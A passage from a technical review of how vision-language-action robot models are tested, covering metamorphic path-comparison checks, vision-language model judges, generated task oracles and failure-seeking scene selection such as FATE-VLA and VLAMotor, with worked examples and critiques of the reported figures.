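| Moved target | the target moves by $\Delta p$ | $\alpha\lVert\Delta p\rVert \lesssim d_F \lesssim \beta\lVert\Delta p\rVert$ |

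The relations for synonyms, added objects and brightness follow a pattern that Valle and colleagues call trajectory consistency, in which the change is irrelevant to the task, so the path should stay about the same. The relations for negated instructions and moved targets follow trajectory variation, in which the path should change in a predictable way.

The moved-target relation has two bounds because an arm may have to bend its joints differently to reach the new position, so its path won't shift by exactly the distance the object moved. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, moving a can by 0.10 m should change the path by between 0.05 and 0.20 m. The change is too small if the robot reaches for the can's old position and too large if it swings wildly. These values are illustrative because the paper doesn't report the ones Valle and colleagues used.

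Some of the tests change more than the definitions suggest. On their project page, Valle and colleagues show "Let's pick up blue plastic bottle" as a follow-up in the synonym relation, and one of their added-object tests increases the number of objects on the table from one to four.

### The Fréchet distance

Valle and colleagues measure the gap between two paths with the Fréchet distance, named after the French mathematician who introduced it in 1906. The usual explanation involves a person and a dog on a leash. Each walks along its own path from start to finish and may slow down or stop, but may not turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both of them finish:

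$$d_F(A,B) = \inf_{a,\,b}\ \max_{t \in [0,1]} \lVert A(a(t)) - B(b(t)) \rVert.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the paths, and $a$ and $b$ are the schedules on which the person and the dog walk them.

Suppose one path runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.40, 0) on the table, in metres, and the other from (0, 0.15) to (0.40, 0.15). If both walkers keep the same pace, the leash is 0.15 m long throughout. No other pacing would allow a shorter leash, because the lines are 0.15 m apart, so the Fréchet distance is 0.15 m. Valle and colleagues used tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m. In a synonym test, these paths would violate the relation at 0.1 m but satisfy it at 0.2 and 0.3 m.

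In a real test both paths start from the same arm pose, so they differ along only part of their length. If the gripper follows the original line but swings out by 0.15 m halfway, the distance is also 0.15 m. The measure depends only on the largest gap between the paths, so it doesn't distinguish a brief detour from a path that is off course almost all the way.

It also ignores timing, since the walkers may stop for any length of time. A robot that freezes over the can for ten seconds gets the same score as one that picks it up at once. The distance doesn't account for whether the gripper is open or closed either, so an arm that closes on empty air can match the original path perfectly. Valle and colleagues include the gripper's orientation in their definition of a trajectory, but the tolerances are in metres, so the distance presumably uses only positions.

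Two other blind spots matter for manipulation:

- **A fumbled grasp.** Suppose the gripper comes down, misses, rises by 8 cm and comes down again. The walker on the clean path can wait 4 cm above the table while the other goes up and down, so the detour adds only 4 cm to the leash. That is well below even the strictest tolerance.
- **The wrong object.** If the robot picks up a 7 Up can that stands 15 cm from the Pepsi can, its path differs from the original by roughly 15 cm. The added-object relation would pass this run at 0.2 m, although a symbolic oracle would fail it immediately.

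### 9,320 follow-up tests

The experiment covers OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T N1.5 and EO-1 on VLATest's four tasks in SimplerEnv. Valle and colleagues kept only scenes in which the model had passed the symbolic oracle, because starting from failures would have inflated the number of violations. This left 1,864 source tests: 728 for EO-1, 406 for SpatialVLA, 386 for π0, 228 for GR00T N1.5 and 116 for OpenVLA. Each source test has one follow-up test per relation, for a total of 9,320 follow-ups. EO-1 accounts for 39 per cent of them, so the totals depend heavily on that model.

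Valle and colleagues also ran the symbolic oracle on every follow-up. The table shows how many follow-ups failed each check.

| Tolerance | Oracle only | Relation only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m (strict) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 1,498 |
| 0.2 m (medium) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 3,034 |
| 0.3 m (lax) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 4,143 |

(The paper prints 8,882 in place of 882, but only 882 fits its total.)

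Adding objects caused the most violations. At the lax tolerance, it had the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 model-task combinations, and negating the instruction had the highest rate in most of the others. Synonym and brightness changes had more moderate rates.

Valle and colleagues conclude that the two checks complement each other, and that 0.2 m offers the best balance because its violations overlap with the oracle's failures while adding new ones. The counts suggest that the checks do measure different things, but the overlap is weak. The oracle failed 4,295 follow-ups, or 46 per cent. It failed 56 per cent (2,519) of those that violated a relation at 0.2 m and 37 per cent of the rest. Valle and colleagues say that the relations largely mirror the oracle at 0.3 m, but at that distance they caught only a third of the oracle's failures.

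### Why the overall violation rates mean little

The relations flagged 77 per cent of follow-ups at the strict tolerance, 48 per cent at the medium one and 25 per cent at the lax one. These rates largely reflect how Valle and colleagues chose the tolerances. They set them near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in preliminary results, so violation rates of roughly 80, 50 and 20 per cent were to be expected however the models behaved. If every path had stayed ten times closer to its original, the same procedure would have produced tolerances of 1, 2 and 3 cm and much the same rates.

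Comparisons at a fixed tolerance are more informative. With a tolerance of 0.2 m throughout, extra objects cause more violations than synonyms. Even the strict tolerance, 0.1 m, is wider than a drinks can and twice the distance at which SimplerEnv counts one object as near another, yet about 80 per cent of the distances exceeded it.

Some of that distance may come from randomness in the models. Measuring how much a synonym added would require knowing how far apart two unchanged runs would have been, but the paper reports no repeated runs of unchanged scenes. Its reported computing time also includes no time for them. Valle and colleagues report a total of 219,168 seconds and an average time per run for each model. Multiplying these averages by six runs for each source test, one for the original and five for the follow-ups, gives exactly that total.

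A better tolerance would come from such repeats. For each model $m$, a tester could run unchanged scenes twice and choose $\delta_m$ so that

$$\Pr\left(d_F(\tau, \tau') > \delta_m\right) = 0.05,$$

where $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the paths from the two runs. Then 5 per cent of unchanged repeats would count as violations. If 30 per cent of synonym tests did, most of those violations would be due to the synonym.

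The size of this correction probably differs between models. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gave four copies of each model the same input. OpenVLA's copies returned identical actions in all four tasks and SpatialVLA's in two, but π0's differed in every task. So randomness inside the model can hardly explain OpenVLA's violations, but it could explain many of π0's.

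As with VLATest's retention rates, some of the symbolic oracle's 4,295 failures would probably have occurred in an unchanged repeat too.

### What counts as obeying "don't pick the apple"

The negated instruction makes the symbolic oracle's verdict ambiguous. The oracle's goal for the source test is that the robot holds the apple in the air. If the follow-up test keeps this goal, the oracle fails a robot that obeys and leaves the apple alone, and passes one that ignores the word "don't".

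The experiment seems to have worked this way. One violation shown on the project page is a follow-up with the instruction "Cease the act of picking blue plastic bottle". Valle and colleagues list it among the cases where the oracle passed both runs, so the robot evidently picked up the bottle and the oracle counted that as a success. If so, some of the failures that "only the oracle" detected were runs in which the robot did what it was told. Negated instructions make up a fifth of all follow-ups (1,864), enough to change the comparison between the two checks considerably. The paper's diagrams break the counts down by relation, so readers can leave this relation out for a cleaner comparison.

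The relation's own rule is not much better for detecting obedience. It requires only that the path change, so a robot that tries to grab the apple, misses and knocks it off the table satisfies it. A robot that stays still can violate the rule because its gripper's path is a single point, and the distance between the two paths is then the distance from that point to the farthest point on the original path. If the original movement never took the gripper more than 0.15 m from its start, staying still changes the path by at most 0.15 m, which is within a tolerance of 0.2 m. A symbolic oracle could test obedience more directly by checking that the apple hasn't moved.

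A larger $\delta$ makes the relation easier to satisfy for synonyms but harder for negated instructions. Valle and colleagues nevertheless report that violations of all five relations became rarer between the strict and medium settings. They presumably reversed the order of the tolerances for negated instructions, with 0.3 m as the strict one, but they don't mention this.

### Whether a different path is a fault

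At the strict tolerance, 3,527 follow-ups passed the symbolic oracle but violated a relation. The earlier study gives good evidence that the oracle misses a lot of bad behaviour. Two engineers watched 908 successful runs and graded each one as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled their disagreements. For picking up an object, a high grade required a direct approach and a steady lift without drops. A medium grade allowed some hesitation or one drop, and a low grade meant repeated failed attempts or a long delay. The two engineers' grades matched well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.85. The totals across the four tasks are as follows.

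| Model | Successful runs | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 116 | 32 | 35 | 49 |
| π0 | 386 | 131 | 79 | 176 |
| SpatialVLA | 406 | 241 | 83 | 82 |
| All | 908 | 404 | 197 | 307 |

π0 and SpatialVLA had almost equal success rates, but SpatialVLA had nearly twice as many high-quality runs, and almost half of π0's successes were of poor quality.

The same table shows a weakness in the path comparison. These three models succeeded in 116, 386 and 406 scenes, exactly matching their numbers of source tests, so the source tests are almost certainly those scenes. If the original paths came from the graded runs, about a third of them were low-quality. A follow-up in which the robot moves smoothly to the can would then violate the relation because its path differs from a clumsy original.

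Some changes also give a good robot a reason to take another path. The setup places an added object about 0.1 m from the target, but the paper describes no check on whether the object is in the arm's way. A good robot would steer around an object in its way, which may partly explain why added objects caused the most violations. The moved-target tests have a similar problem. The project page labels one test, in which a 7 Up can moved 10 cm diagonally, a "reachability failure". If the arm couldn't reach the can, the change was not a valid perturbation.

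To find out what kinds of failure the checks detect, Valle and colleagues selected 192 of the 7,899 failures they counted, half from violated relations and half from the symbolic oracle. Two experts watched the source and follow-up videos and described what had gone wrong. One of the researchers then grouped the descriptions into a taxonomy, and another refined it with suggestions from three language models. It has three main categories:

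- **Planning and reasoning.** These failures include unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order. They dominate among the failures that only the symbolic oracle detected.
- **Motion.** Failures of movement are common among violated relations. Typical cases are needlessly long paths, and oscillation or sudden corrections.
- **Manipulation.** This category is about how the robot handles objects, for instance with an unstable grasp. Violated relations often exposed these failures as well.

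Collisions, with other objects or with the surroundings, also turned up often when a relation was violated.

Planning failures and movement failures are hard to separate. If the robot doesn't lift an object high enough, the task counts as unfinished and therefore as a failure of planning and reasoning, although the gripper may have slipped. The sample was meant to cover as many models, relations and tasks as possible, so it can't establish how common each type of failure is.

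More importantly, the experts' task was to explain why the model had failed, which assumes that it had. To find out how many violations are real faults, experts would have to grade follow-up runs without knowing which ones had violated a relation. They could use the earlier study's website for grading videos. If they graded the violating runs no worse than the others, the path comparison would mostly be detecting harmless variation.

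### Judging a single run by how smooth it is

*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* also tried to predict the engineers' grades automatically, without a second run for comparison. It tested five measures of quality and eight of uncertainty. The most consistent quality measure tracks how abruptly the gripper changes speed. If $p_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$, the measure averages the size of

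$$\Delta^2 p_t = p_t - 2p_{t-1} + p_{t-2}.$$

A gripper that moves steadily through 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm scores zero. One that moves through 0, 2, 1 and 3 cm scores 3 cm because it goes forward, back and forward again.

Jerkier runs generally had lower grades. In the pick-up task, the rank correlation between this measure and the grades was 0.65 for OpenVLA, 0.70 for π0 and 0.56 for SpatialVLA, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was weaker elsewhere, at 0.38 for π0 and 0.07 for OpenVLA in the move-near task. One reason is that the engineers marked a run down if the object ended up in a different orientation, since an open bottle might spill, and the gripper's speed doesn't reflect the object's orientation. Without those runs, the correlation for π0 rose to 0.48.

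The uncertainty measures are meant to capture how confident the model was. Four use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible actions, and the other four use the actions themselves, for example how much they jump from one step to the next. The measures based on probabilities were unreliable for π0. One that rises as the model's top choice becomes less likely had a correlation of 0.60 with poor grades in the pick-up task but −0.66 in the put-on task, where π0's more confident runs tended to get worse grades. This inconsistency may be because π0 doesn't choose its actions from a list, so the researchers had to take the probabilities from an earlier stage of the network.

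The best measure for telling successful runs from failed ones was whether the gripper kept getting closer to where it needed to be. Computing it requires the positions of the object and the destination, which is much of the information a symbolic oracle uses. Smoothness can be measured without those positions and would be easy to add to the path comparison. A tester could check whether the follow-up run was jerkier than the original, since a jerkier path is closer to a fault than one that is merely different.

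### A vision-language model as judge

Every automatic judge of robot behaviour has some weakness of this kind. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 of them and found that the easier to obtain and more frequent a judge's verdicts are, the less one can learn about the task from a high score. Two recent systems try to judge the task itself while reducing the work of writing a goal for every instruction.

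*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose vision-language model to evaluate the robot's runs. The model receives the frames of a video in order, along with the robot's instruction, and outputs whether the robot succeeded. A second prompt, which contains the engineers' grading rules, is used to get a quality grade. The method needs only a video, so it could work on real robots too, although the study used only simulated runs.

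Saurabh and colleagues built the test set from the graded runs, selecting 516 successes, divided equally among the three grades, and 516 failures. They first tried six models on a small sample. The four open-source models classified every video as a success, so the full experiment used only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ten repetitions. In the table, precision is the share of "success" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of successful runs that the model classified as successes. The share of failures caught can be calculated from precision and recall because half of the videos showed failures.

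| Judge | Task | Precision | Recall | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Pick up | 78% | 54% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | Move near | 84% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | Put on | 96% | 75% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | Put in | 98% | 74% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Pick up | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Move near | 56% | 73% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Put on | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Put in | 78% | 65% | 82% |

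Overall, GPT-4.1 classified about 72 per cent of the videos correctly and Gemini about 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gemini is a poor choice for finding failures, since it classified more than half of the failed runs in the pick-up and move-near tasks as successful. GPT-4.1 caught most failures, but in the move-near task it also classified three quarters of the successful runs as failures.

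The equal split between successes and failures makes both models look more reliable than they would be in generated scenes, where robots fail much more often than they succeed. Suppose a robot completes 100 of 1,000 pick-up runs. At the rates in the table, GPT-4.1 would recognise 54 of the successes but would also label about 140 of the 900 failures as successes, so nearly three quarters of its "success" labels would be wrong.

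The models typically erred by passing a robot that had almost finished the task, or one that had made the right movements with the wrong object. In one video the robot put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can, and the model passed it. The models had more trouble grading the quality of successful runs. GPT-4.1 gave the correct grade to between 19 and 48 per cent of them, depending on the task, and Gemini to between 20 and 30 per cent, while a random choice among the three grades would be right a third of the time. The models' confidence was little help in spotting errors, and Gemini's was close to the maximum for nearly every answer, right or wrong.

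Each verdict cost about 3 cents and took about seven seconds, so judging all 9,320 follow-ups from the metamorphic study would cost around $280. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one might do much better.

### Oracles generated from the instruction

Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *MANGO*, kept the symbolic oracle but had AI models write it. MANGO works in three stages:

1. From a set of instructions, it builds a library of basic tasks such as pick, place, open and close.
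2. For each basic task, it writes a check that uses functions in the simulator. The check for "open the fridge", for instance, asks the simulator whether the fridge door is open.
3. It splits a new instruction into basic tasks, puts them in order and attaches the checks.

At each stage one model proposes a solution, others look for errors in it, and a judge model accepts it or sends it back. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the result is

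$$O = (O_{\text{open fridge}} \parallel O_{\text{pick bottle}}) \prec O_{\text{place bottle in fridge}} \prec O_{\text{close fridge}},$$

where $\parallel$ means "in either order" and $\prec$ means "before". If the robot fails, the tester learns at which step.

Valle and colleagues tried this on ten long tasks from LIBERO and 24 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot in RoboCasa, generating ten oracles for each task. In LIBERO 79 per cent of the oracles ran without errors, and in RoboCasa 93 per cent did. Excluding the 37 that didn't, the generated oracles agreed with the handwritten ones in 91 per cent of 2,814 runs (99 per cent in LIBERO and 87 per cent in RoboCasa).

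MANGO was at fault in only some of its disagreements with the handwritten oracle. In some runs, the robot dropped a bottle outside a cabinet and then pushed it in by closing the door. The handwritten oracle passed these runs, while MANGO's detected that the robot had skipped the placing step. The paper reports 48 such cases, but its own counts for the three tasks involved add up to only 25. In another 85 runs, MANGO reported a failure because it had filled in a simulator function incorrectly. In 48 other runs, all from one task, the object bounced out of its container after the robot had put it there. MANGO passed these runs and the handwritten oracle failed them. Valle and colleagues blame the simulator's physics and side with MANGO, though the handwritten oracle was right that the container was empty.

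To check whether MANGO identified the correct step, the researchers watched 336 failed runs. It was right in 78 per cent of them, including all 96 from LIBERO. In a first attempt, it was right in only 50 per cent, largely because of errors in two simulator functions. In LIBERO, the function that checks whether an object is in the air measured the object's height from the floor, and in some scenes the threshold was lower than the tabletop, so objects still standing on the table counted as lifted.

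## How FATE-VLA and VLAMotor learn where failures lie

VLATest draws its scenes at random, but two systems from June 2026 choose theirs. FATE-VLA trains a small statistical model on the runs so far and uses it to predict where the robot will fail next. VLAMotor compares the actions a VLA model is about to take with the robot actions in its training data, and turns failures into new training examples.

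### Spreading tests out

FATE-VLA builds on adaptive random testing, which Chen, Leung and Mak introduced for ordinary software in *Adaptive Random Testing* (2004). They reasoned that the inputs that break a program are often close together. In their example, a program should check whether x + y is greater than 4, but the programmer typed 3, so it fails only in the strip where x + y is between 3 and 4. If testing (2.2, 2.2) doesn't reveal the bug, (2.1, 2.1) is a poor next choice because it is so close.

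The basic version, which *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes as the first implementation, works as follows:

1. Generate a fixed number of random candidates, for instance ten.
2. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test that has already run.
3. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest.

Suppose a robot has attempted two scenes, with a can at (0.10, 0.10) in the first and (0.30, 0.20) in the second, in metres. Candidate A has the can at (0.10, 0.14), 4 cm from the nearest earlier position. Candidate B has it at (0.30, 0.40), 20 cm from the nearest earlier position, so the method runs B.

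Chen and colleagues tried this on 12 small numerical programs with planted errors and counted the tests needed to find the first failure. Adaptive random testing needed 1 to 52 per cent fewer tests than random testing, depending on the program. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, later compared the two methods on 3,727 faulty programs. For a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly better, and calculating the distances took so long that random testing usually found a failure in less time.

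The time spent calculating distances matters little when testing robots. With ten candidates per test, 200 tests need about 200,000 distance calculations, which take about a second, whereas a single run in VLATest took almost 20 seconds. The small benefit is a more serious objection than the computing time.

### Predicting the next failure

FATE-VLA adds a surrogate model that uses the object's type, position and orientation to predict whether the robot will fail. This takes fewer resources than running the experiment. FATE-VLA retrains the surrogate as new results come in.

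The developers tried two kinds of surrogate, a decision tree and a random forest. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object is a bottle and whether it stands more than 30 cm from the arm. A random forest trains many trees on different random samples of the runs and averages their predictions, which makes it less sensitive to a few odd results. FATE-VLA's forest has 150 trees. A tree can learn how conditions interact, for example that a robot fails only with bottles lying down at the left edge of the table. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a similar search for failures in pick-and-place tasks, uses logistic regression and acknowledges that this misses more complicated interactions.

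One version of FATE-VLA gives each candidate scene $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \alpha\, p(x) + (1-\alpha)\, d(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(0.85, \frac{i}{N}\right),$$

where $p(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure, $d(x)$ is a scaled distance to the earlier tests, $i$ is the number of the current test and $N$ is the total, here 200. Early on, the surrogate has seen few runs and its predictions are unreliable, so distance counts for more.

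Take candidates A and B again, with their distances scaled so that the larger is 1. Suppose the forest gives A an 80 per cent chance of failure, because the robot has dropped a can nearby, and gives B a 30 per cent chance.

| Candidate | Predicted failure | Distance | Score at test 80 ($\alpha$ = 0.4) | Score at test 160 ($\alpha$ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 | **0.68** |
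| B | 0.30 | 1.00 | **0.72** | 0.44 |

At test 80, FATE-VLA would explore the untested part of the table, and at test 160 it would return to where it predicts a failure. With these numbers, the preference changes at test 124. From test 170 onwards, $\alpha$ stays at 0.85, so distance always keeps some weight.

The developers also tested three other versions. Two sort the candidates by the surrogate's predictions, one using a tree and the other a forest. The third adds a single tree to adaptive random testing.

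### What the guidance found

The experiment used one simulated task, picking up an object, with seven different objects. Each of six methods (random testing, adaptive random testing and the four guided versions) generated 200 tests for each of four VLA models in each of ten repetitions, for a total of 48,000 runs. The table shows failure rates.

| Model | Random | Adaptive random | Best guided version |
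|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

(The developers call these figures medians of the ten repeats. With 200 tests per repeat, a median would have to be a multiple of 0.25, and 35.6 is not, so they are probably averages.)

Choosing the best of four versions after seeing the results makes guided testing look slightly better than it is. But even the weakest guided version reached 52.7 per cent for EO-1, 62.8 for GR00T and 65.1 for π0, so the advantage over random testing is real.

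Spreading the tests out added at most 1.5 percentage points to the failure rate on its own, and the developers conclude that diversity alone contributes little. But the failure rate was unlikely to show a benefit, because if failures fill 36 per cent of the space of possible scenes, evenly spread tests will land on them about 36 per cent of the time, as random tests do. Chen and colleagues designed the method to find the first failure sooner in programs that failed on fewer than 0.2 per cent of inputs. GR00T fails so often that random testing finds its first failure after about three tests. Spreading tests out might still uncover a wider range of failures, which a count of failures doesn't measure.

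OpenVLA is at the opposite limit. It fails in 95 of 100 random scenes, so no search can find failures much more often than random sampling does, and the developers see no justification for using complex methods on it. It does badly even in SimplerEnv's hand-made scenes, where it completes 4.2 per cent of tasks with the WidowX arm, compared with 61.9 per cent for GR00T N1.5, according to public scores that *NoTVLA* (2025) collected.

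For the other three models, guided testing produces many more failures, but their variety does not increase in proportion. FATE-VLA measures how much of the range of robot behaviour the failed runs cover. Random testing of GR00T produced about 71 failures per repeat, which covered 78.2 per cent of that range, while the best guided version produced about 131 and covered 83.0 per cent. That version also found failures for only 84.8 per cent of the objects, compared with 95.7 per cent under random testing, presumably because it kept testing the objects that had already caused the most failures.

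It is unclear how much the surrogate learned beyond which objects are difficult. A tester could identify those objects without machine learning by running ten random scenes with each of the seven objects, then using the remaining 130 tests on the objects with the most failures. If this simple rule produced a failure rate near 65 per cent, what the surrogate learned about positions and orientations would add little. The experiment doesn't include this comparison.

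A surrogate also can't distinguish hard scenes from impossible ones. If an object lies beyond the arm's reach, every run fails and the search learns to return to similar scenes, so it could waste many more tests on them than random testing would. Q-DEG, another search system, therefore looks for scenes that are hard but still solvable.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

FATE-VLA reports that GR00T's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%". Only the selection of scenes changed, not the network.

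A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 per cent of all possible scenes are easy and GR00T fails in 10 per cent of them, while the other 40 per cent are hard and it fails in 74 per cent of those. Random testing gives a failure rate of

$$0.60 \times 10\% + 0.40 \times 74\% = 35.6\%.$$

If a search learns to take about 86 per cent of its tests from the hard scenes, the overall failure rate rises to about 65 per cent, even though GR00T performs as well as before in both kinds of scene.

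The 35.6 per cent figure estimates how often GR00T fails in scenes generated this way and, based on 2,000 runs, should be accurate to about two points. It would apply to a particular kitchen only if the generator used the same objects in the same places as often as they occur there. Drawing tests according to their expected frequency in use is an old idea in random testing, and Chen and colleagues say it is popular partly because it allows estimates of reliability.

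The 65.3 per cent measures how productive the search is. In 200 runs, a developer would find about 131 failures, compared with 71 from random testing. The figure depends on the number of tests, the cap on $\alpha$ and how easily the surrogate can predict a model's failures, so it's a poor basis for comparing models. For example, EO-1 and GR00T fail about equally often in random scenes, but GR00T's failure rate is five points higher under the best guided version.

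*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three jobs: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. Someone deciding whether to let a robot into a kitchen needs the third. A biased search can still provide it if the tester corrects for the bias, a technique called importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the search picks it, the estimated failure rate after $n$ tests is

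$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\, \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it didn't.

In the example, the search picks hard scenes a little over twice as often as they occur, so each failure there counts as 0.46 of a failure. It picks easy scenes less often than they occur, so each failure there counts as 4.4. In 200 tests, the search finds on average 128 failures in hard scenes and 2.7 in easy ones. The correction changes these to about 59 and 12, a total of about 71 out of 200, or 35.6 per cent again.

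FATE-VLA can't easily use this correction. It always runs the candidate with the highest score, and the scores change as the surrogate learns, so the probability of picking a given scene is hard to calculate. It would be simpler to run some tests on random scenes and calculate the failure rate from those alone. But fifty random tests would estimate GR00T's failure rate only to within about 13 percentage points, so a reliable estimate would use a large share of the available tests.

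*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for making failure probability estimation the main goal, since any method that maps the whole distribution of failures will also find individual failures. Pure searches tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). FATE-VLA's score includes distance, which partly guards against this.

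A surrogate can also be useful after testing. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests real robots using a Gaussian process as the surrogate, which gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The surrogate predicts the outcome for every combination of factors, including untested ones. The researchers then chose where to record new demonstrations in two ways, using either observed failures or combinations where the surrogate confidently predicted failure. For one task, a test run had produced only 24 failures to choose from, while the surrogate's predictions covered every combination.

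### How VLAMotor scores a scene before running it

To choose its first tests, VLAMotor examines the VLA model's internals and compares each candidate scene, generated by VLATest, with the model's training data. It doesn't need earlier failures for this step.

When a VLA model processes an image and an instruction, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal representation of the scene. Scenes that the network treats as similar have similar numbers. VLAMotor selects its tests in four steps:

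1. It computes the representation of each candidate and finds the closest training examples.
2. It checks how well the action the model proposes agrees with the actions in those examples. The less they agree, the higher the candidate's uncertainty score.
3. It keeps the candidates with the highest scores, up to the number of tests the tester can afford.
4. It removes candidates whose representations are close to each other, since these would probably expose the same fault, and fills the gaps with the next most uncertain ones.

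For models such as π0.5 that output continuous numbers, the support for a proposed action $\hat{a}$ is

$$S(\hat{a}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \exp\left(-\lVert \hat{a} - a_j \rVert^2/\gamma\right)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp(-d_j/\tau).$$

$a_j$ is the action in training example $j$, $d_j$ is that example's distance from the candidate, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ control how quickly support fades as actions and scenes become less alike. The uncertainty score is $-\log(S + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined when $S = 0$.

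Suppose the model proposes moving the gripper 2 cm to the left, and three training examples are equally close. If the gripper moved 2 cm left in all three, the support is 1 and the uncertainty is 0. If it moved 2 cm left in one, 1 cm right in another and 2 cm right in the third, then with $\gamma$ = 4 cm² the support falls to 0.37 and the uncertainty rises to about 1. VLAMotor would rank the second scene higher. For models that choose from a list of actions, it measures uncertainty by dividing the support for the best alternative by the support for the model's choice.

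The score measures disagreement with the nearest training examples, and distance only determines which examples count and their relative weights. VLAMotor says that the formula favours scenes far from the training data, but it doesn't, because adding the same amount to every distance $d_j$ multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which then cancels out. A scene unlike anything in the training data still gets an uncertainty of 0 if the model does what the robot did in the nearest examples.

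This matters because models often fail by copying a familiar movement. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model often keeps reaching for the object or place it knows from similar training scenes, even when the instruction names a different one. If VLAMotor's nearest examples are those familiar scenes, the wrong movement will look well supported, and the scene may never be included in the test set.

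VLAMotor also needs access to the network and its training data, whereas FATE-VLA needs only the results of runs. However, VLAMotor can rank thousands of candidates without simulating any of them.

### How much room random testing left

The VLAMotor paper compares its method with VLATest on RT-1-X and OpenVLA, using 100 tests for each combination of model and task, or 800 tests per method.

| Method | Failed runs | Failure rate | Trajectory coverage |
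|---|---|---|---|
| VLATest | 669 of 800 | 83.62% | 63.75% |
| VLAMotor | 723 of 800 | 90.38% | 82.68% |

VLAMotor found 54 more failures than VLATest. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is an increase of only 8 per cent, whereas FATE-VLA's best version found 83 per cent more failures of GR00T than random testing did. VLAMotor had little room to do better, because only 131 of VLATest's 800 scenes ended in success, and VLAMotor reduced that number by about two fifths. A model that passes most random scenes would be a much more informative test of the selection method.

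The baseline failure rate is also surprisingly low. In the VLATest study, RT-1-X and OpenVLA failed on average in about 94 per cent of random scenes across the same four tasks, which is more than the 90.38 per cent in the scenes VLAMotor selected. VLAMotor presumably used easier settings, such as fewer extra objects. A change of settings can therefore shift the failure rate by more than VLAMotor's selection method did.

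The gain in trajectory coverage is larger, but it's easy to obtain. On a table of about 100 cells, VLATest's 63.75 per cent is about what 100 random positions would cover, and VLAMotor's 82.68 per cent matches about 175 random positions. Putting the target in a different cell each time would reach 100 per cent in about 100 tests, without using any information about the model.

Across all three models, including π0.5, 1,108 of VLAMotor's 1,200 tests (92.33 per cent) ended in failure. VLAMotor calls the other 92 tests ineffective and attributes 58 of them to VLATest's candidates. Calling them ineffective makes sense if the goal is to collect failures, but a passed test is as informative as a failed one for estimating how often a robot fails.

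### Why π0.5 failed 96 per cent of the time

π0.5, the newest of the three models, failed 385 of 400 tests, compared with 362 for RT-1-X and 361 for OpenVLA. VLAMotor takes the high rate as evidence that its method works on different kinds of model, but it gives no random baseline for π0.5. It leaves π0.5 out of that comparison because VLATest doesn't support the model, even though the π0.5 tests used VLATest's candidates. Running π0.5 on a random selection of the same candidates would have shown how many of the 385 failures were due to VLAMotor's selection.

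A mismatch between the network and the robot could explain most of these failures. Developers release VLA models as checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved at different stages of training, and some suit only one kind of robot. VLAMotor's description of its experiments doesn't name the π0.5 checkpoint or mention adapting it to the simulated robot before the first round of tests. Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, publishes three checkpoints in *openpi*: a base version meant for further training, one for LIBERO, and one for DROID, a standard set-up with a Franka arm. None is for Google's robot or the WidowX, the two arms in SimplerEnv. So unless VLAMotor's developers trained their own version or found one elsewhere, they probably tested a network that hadn't been trained to control the simulated arm.

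In *LAP* (2026), the base version of π0.5 and OpenVLA, used without adaptation, failed to produce meaningful movements on any of the robots tested. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), an unadapted π0.5 on a real robot reached the right object in 70 to 80 per cent of picking runs but never grasped it. The researchers attribute the failed grasps to differences in the gripper and the position of the camera. In the RoboTwin simulator, the unadapted model completed none of the tasks.

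If the same thing happened in VLAMotor, the 96 per cent mostly reflects the choice of checkpoint, not the difficulty of the scenes. Running π0.5 in a few very easy scenes, with one familiar object in the middle of an empty table, would help check this. If it fails there too, the model needs adapting before anyone searches for its weak points.

### Turning failures into training examples

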